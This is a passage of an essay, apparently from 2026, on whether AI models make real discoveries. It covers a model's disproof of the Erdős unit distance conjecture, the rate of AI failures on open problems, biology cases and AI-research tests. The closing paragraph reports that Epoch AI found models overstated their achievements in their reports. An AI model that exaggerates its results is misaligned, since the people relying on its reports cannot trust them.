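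The original proof gave no figure for the gain in the exponent. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues needs only one prime, such as 101, and gives a gain of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened each step and increased the gain to 0.014114. At that rate, n still has to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10²¹ to double the guaranteed number of partners, so a useful example would be too large to draw. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) reports that a separate calculation, with data and code for checking it by computer, has since increased the gain to about 0.0316.

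### Whether experts would have found it

Noga Alon, who works on such problems, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this one. In the companion paper, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explains why they might still have missed the answer. A person would have had to meet four conditions:

1. Spend a long time on the problem.
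2. Try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said that it was true.
3. Believe that Erdős's construction was worth extending to other number fields.
4. Know enough class field theory to see that existing results could finish the argument.

If each of the four conditions held for one in ten of the people who might have tried, and the conditions were independent, one person in 10,000 would have met all four. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and assuming independence probably overstates the fraction, because people who spend years studying distances between points are less likely than number theorists to know about class field towers.

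Daniel Litt, a mathematician who helped to check the proof, concludes from such cases that if a famous problem stays open because the people working on it share a mistaken belief or don't know the area whose ideas they need, then specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Sawin explains in the companion paper that the obvious way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number field and let the circle grow. This gives Erdős's own bound again for any field, so a mathematician who tried it would conclude that the choice of field made no difference and would have no reason to try a whole sequence of fields.

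Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample among number fields, but only fields of limited degree. Tsimerman had also thought of letting the degree grow, but this seemed "very scary" because there are many ways to set up the calculation and intuition gives little help with any of them. Tsimerman suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can continue such a calculation for longer.

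Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, tried to estimate how difficult the proof was. Imagine a list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient list takes k bits (yes-or-no choices) to write down, and the expert then needs time t to finish, a rough measure of difficulty is

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible list. Three bits make only eight lists, while 20 bits make about a million. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be:

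1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes bounded.

Sawin supplied the third hint and thought it would help a great deal, though probably not enough to make the rest routine. Gowers guesses that the whole list of hints is fairly short. He gives surprising hints extra weight, because even a short hint can be hard to think of. The closely related problem of how few different distances n points can have needed a much longer list, because Larry Guth and Nets Katz solved it with several surprising ideas from elsewhere. Gowers, too, had worked a little on the conjecture and had never considered that it might be false. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it rather than proved it, since a proof would probably have required a major new idea.

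Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample if someone had gathered them a month earlier, asked them to look for one, and had them spend as long on it as they later spent on the model's proof. This is plausible, because they all understood the proof quickly. But the organiser would have had to know that the conjecture might be false, which is Gowers's first hint, and that number theorists were the people to ask, which is most of the connection between the fields. Wood also says that without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to bring those people together.

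### A new connection or a patient search

OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's written reasoning about the problem. According to Arul Shankar, another of the number theorists, most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample with ideas from many areas of mathematics. The model moved quickly through these ideas until it reached the important one, which it worked out methodically. Before that, it had written that the best arrangements might involve equations of enormous degree, which could be an opportunity as well as an obstacle, and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." Written reasoning can misdescribe a model's computation, as Claude's account of addition showed, but this text at least records which ideas the model tried before it had an answer.

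So the model did search, more persistently than most people would and with a wider knowledge of mathematics. The connection is still real, because human mathematicians also try things that have worked elsewhere, and a search across all of mathematics would never end without some ability to recognise a promising idea. AlphaGo's search found move 37 with the help of networks that had learned to judge positions, but it only ever chose among moves on a Go board. OpenAI's model had to choose among methods from different fields, and the problem did not mention number fields or towers. By the earlier definitions, this is combination, of a more demanding kind than the laboratory questions require, since those specify the facts to look up.

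The fields all belong to mathematics, and they were closer than OpenAI's phrase "a very different part of mathematics" suggests. Erdős had used the Gaussian integers on this problem 80 years earlier. Other mathematicians had used class field towers to pack spheres in many dimensions and to design error-correcting codes. Akshay Venkatesh and Jordan Ellenberg had used an argument much like the fourth step of the construction. Wood complains that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work.

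Other researchers soon used the link. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (July 2026) applies number fields to a different question, about points and the lines through them. Its author's first idea was to use number fields of high degree to reach an exponent of 4/5. GPT-5.6 Pro proposed replacing one part of the construction with a particular lattice (a regular arrangement of points), which improved the exponent to 2/3, the best possible. The author calls this step decisive and credits it entirely to the model.

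In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (June 2026), Patel accepted the disproof as an example of what the original question had asked for. He then proposed harder tests, such as inventing a concept that unifies several fields, and admitted to "totally moving the goalpost". Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos, distinguishes between joining two existing bodies of theory and building a new one. In a chance conversation, the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised a formula that the number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found while studying the Riemann hypothesis, because the same formula describes the energy levels of atomic nuclei. Sanderson thinks a model that knows both subjects should be able to see such a likeness without a chance conversation. Galois's theory of symmetry, by contrast, was a new theory, and mathematicians took decades to appreciate it, so it would be hard to turn into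 a training exercise. The summary of a September interview in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) likewise describes current models as able to combine known techniques but weak at building theories.

The disproof is also evidence about the explanations from 2025. The model had no background process for pairing ideas, and nothing suggests that its weights changed while it worked, so neither of the features that Gwern considered missing was necessary for this result. But OpenAI had given the model the problem, and Gwern was mainly concerned with connections that nobody has thought to ask for, such as Swanson's. Solving a stated problem is not evidence that a model would make those connections.

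Kokotajlo's explanation fits better, because developers did go on to train models more heavily on tasks with checkable results. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, mentions this shift as a possible reason for the change since 2025. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced the connection. The model probably learned about class field towers from text in pretraining, and may have learned to persist with an unpromising calculation when it was later rewarded for correct answers. Researchers could in principle test this by giving the base model many attempts at the same problem, as they have with competition mathematics. But a base model would so rarely write several pages of correct argument that its failure would be little evidence about whether it had the idea.

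### How many attempts fail

Wood also warns that people who read about this success do not see all the times a model has wrongly claimed a proof. One published discovery shows that a model can make such a connection, but estimating how often it does so requires a count of the attempts.

Some months before the disproof, the mathematician Terence Tao told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI tools had helped to solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems. People had barely worked on almost all of those 50, and the typical solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. When researchers ran the tools on every problem in the list, the success rate was about 1% or 2% per problem. At that rate, a run through 600 open problems would produce six to twelve solutions, and a reader who saw only those would greatly overestimate how often the tool succeeds.

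A much larger batch followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore made at least some progress on about 9% of them. This isn't directly comparable with Tao's figure, because the problems were different and the 9% includes partial results.

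OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checkable proofs, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with such proofs. A fully checked proof could not contain an error of that kind, so the remaining risk is mainly in the other 55%.

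Neither count separates solutions that linked distant fields from those that carefully applied a standard method. To estimate how often models make such connections, specialists would have to check the 372 problems and record which proofs used tools from outside the problem's area.

Broader counts suggest that discovery has sped up in some fields but not clearly in others. METR collected public records up to August 2026 and found a sharp rise in reports of security flaws in software. The file-transfer program cURL had nine in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, although its results are harder to count. METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the development of Stockfish. If a general ability to connect ideas were the main limit on discovery, the gains might be more even. However, METR lists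 several other possible reasons for the difference, including how much money people spend on each kind of search and how much AI companies keep secret.

### Two cases from biology

A hypothesis in biology has to survive an experiment, and it matters whether the experiment came before or after the model's proposal.

In February 2025, Google presented its AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of Gemini propose hypotheses and criticise them. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how one family of mobile genetic elements, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, gets into so many different species. His laboratory had already found, but not yet published, that the elements build their own protein shells and attach tails taken from different viruses, and that the type of tail determines which bacteria they can enter. One of the system's five hypotheses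 matched this answer.

The laboratory's experiments had thus confirmed the idea before the system proposed it. Participants in the discussion Demski had started gave two reasons for caution. Someone who already knows the answer is likely to recognise it in a list of five, and the researchers had apparently given the system a related finding they had published earlier. The system may still have made a useful inference, but that finding made the inference easier.

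*Robin* (2025), by Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse, describes a group of language-model agents that read papers, suggest experiments and analyse the results, while people do the laboratory work. The researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and later picked out ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The researchers then tested ripasudil in laboratory cultures and found that it increased the cells' uptake of debris.

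This is closer to Swanson's work on magnesium, since it connects an existing drug with a disease the drug was not developed for. The example is modest, though, because both conditions affect the eye, so the two research areas are closely related. A result in cultured cells is also far from a treatment that works in patients.

### Inventing a method and answering an open question

Investigators reported failures as well as successes in two tests from AI research. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, describes the first in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October. The group asked models to invent a way of training neural networks as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Two newer models did better,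 though they did not fully solve the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less clearly defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They chose two research questions that other scientists had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original scientists reviewed the results and rejected both.

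These tests covered only one method and two questions, too few to give a general success rate, and neither test specifically required a link between distant fields. They weaken the simple explanation that mathematics has advanced fastest because its results are easy to check, since Epoch AI's task also had a measurable result. A model can try hundreds of ideas for a proof in writing, but it has to run an experiment to learn whether a training method works. Each wrong guess therefore uses more resources, which makes it less useful to try many ideas without first picking out the promising ones.

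Epoch AI also found that the models overstated their achievements in their reports. A mathematician, or often a computer, can catch an exaggerated claim by checking the proof, but checking a claim about a new training method or a drug usually requires repeating the experiment.
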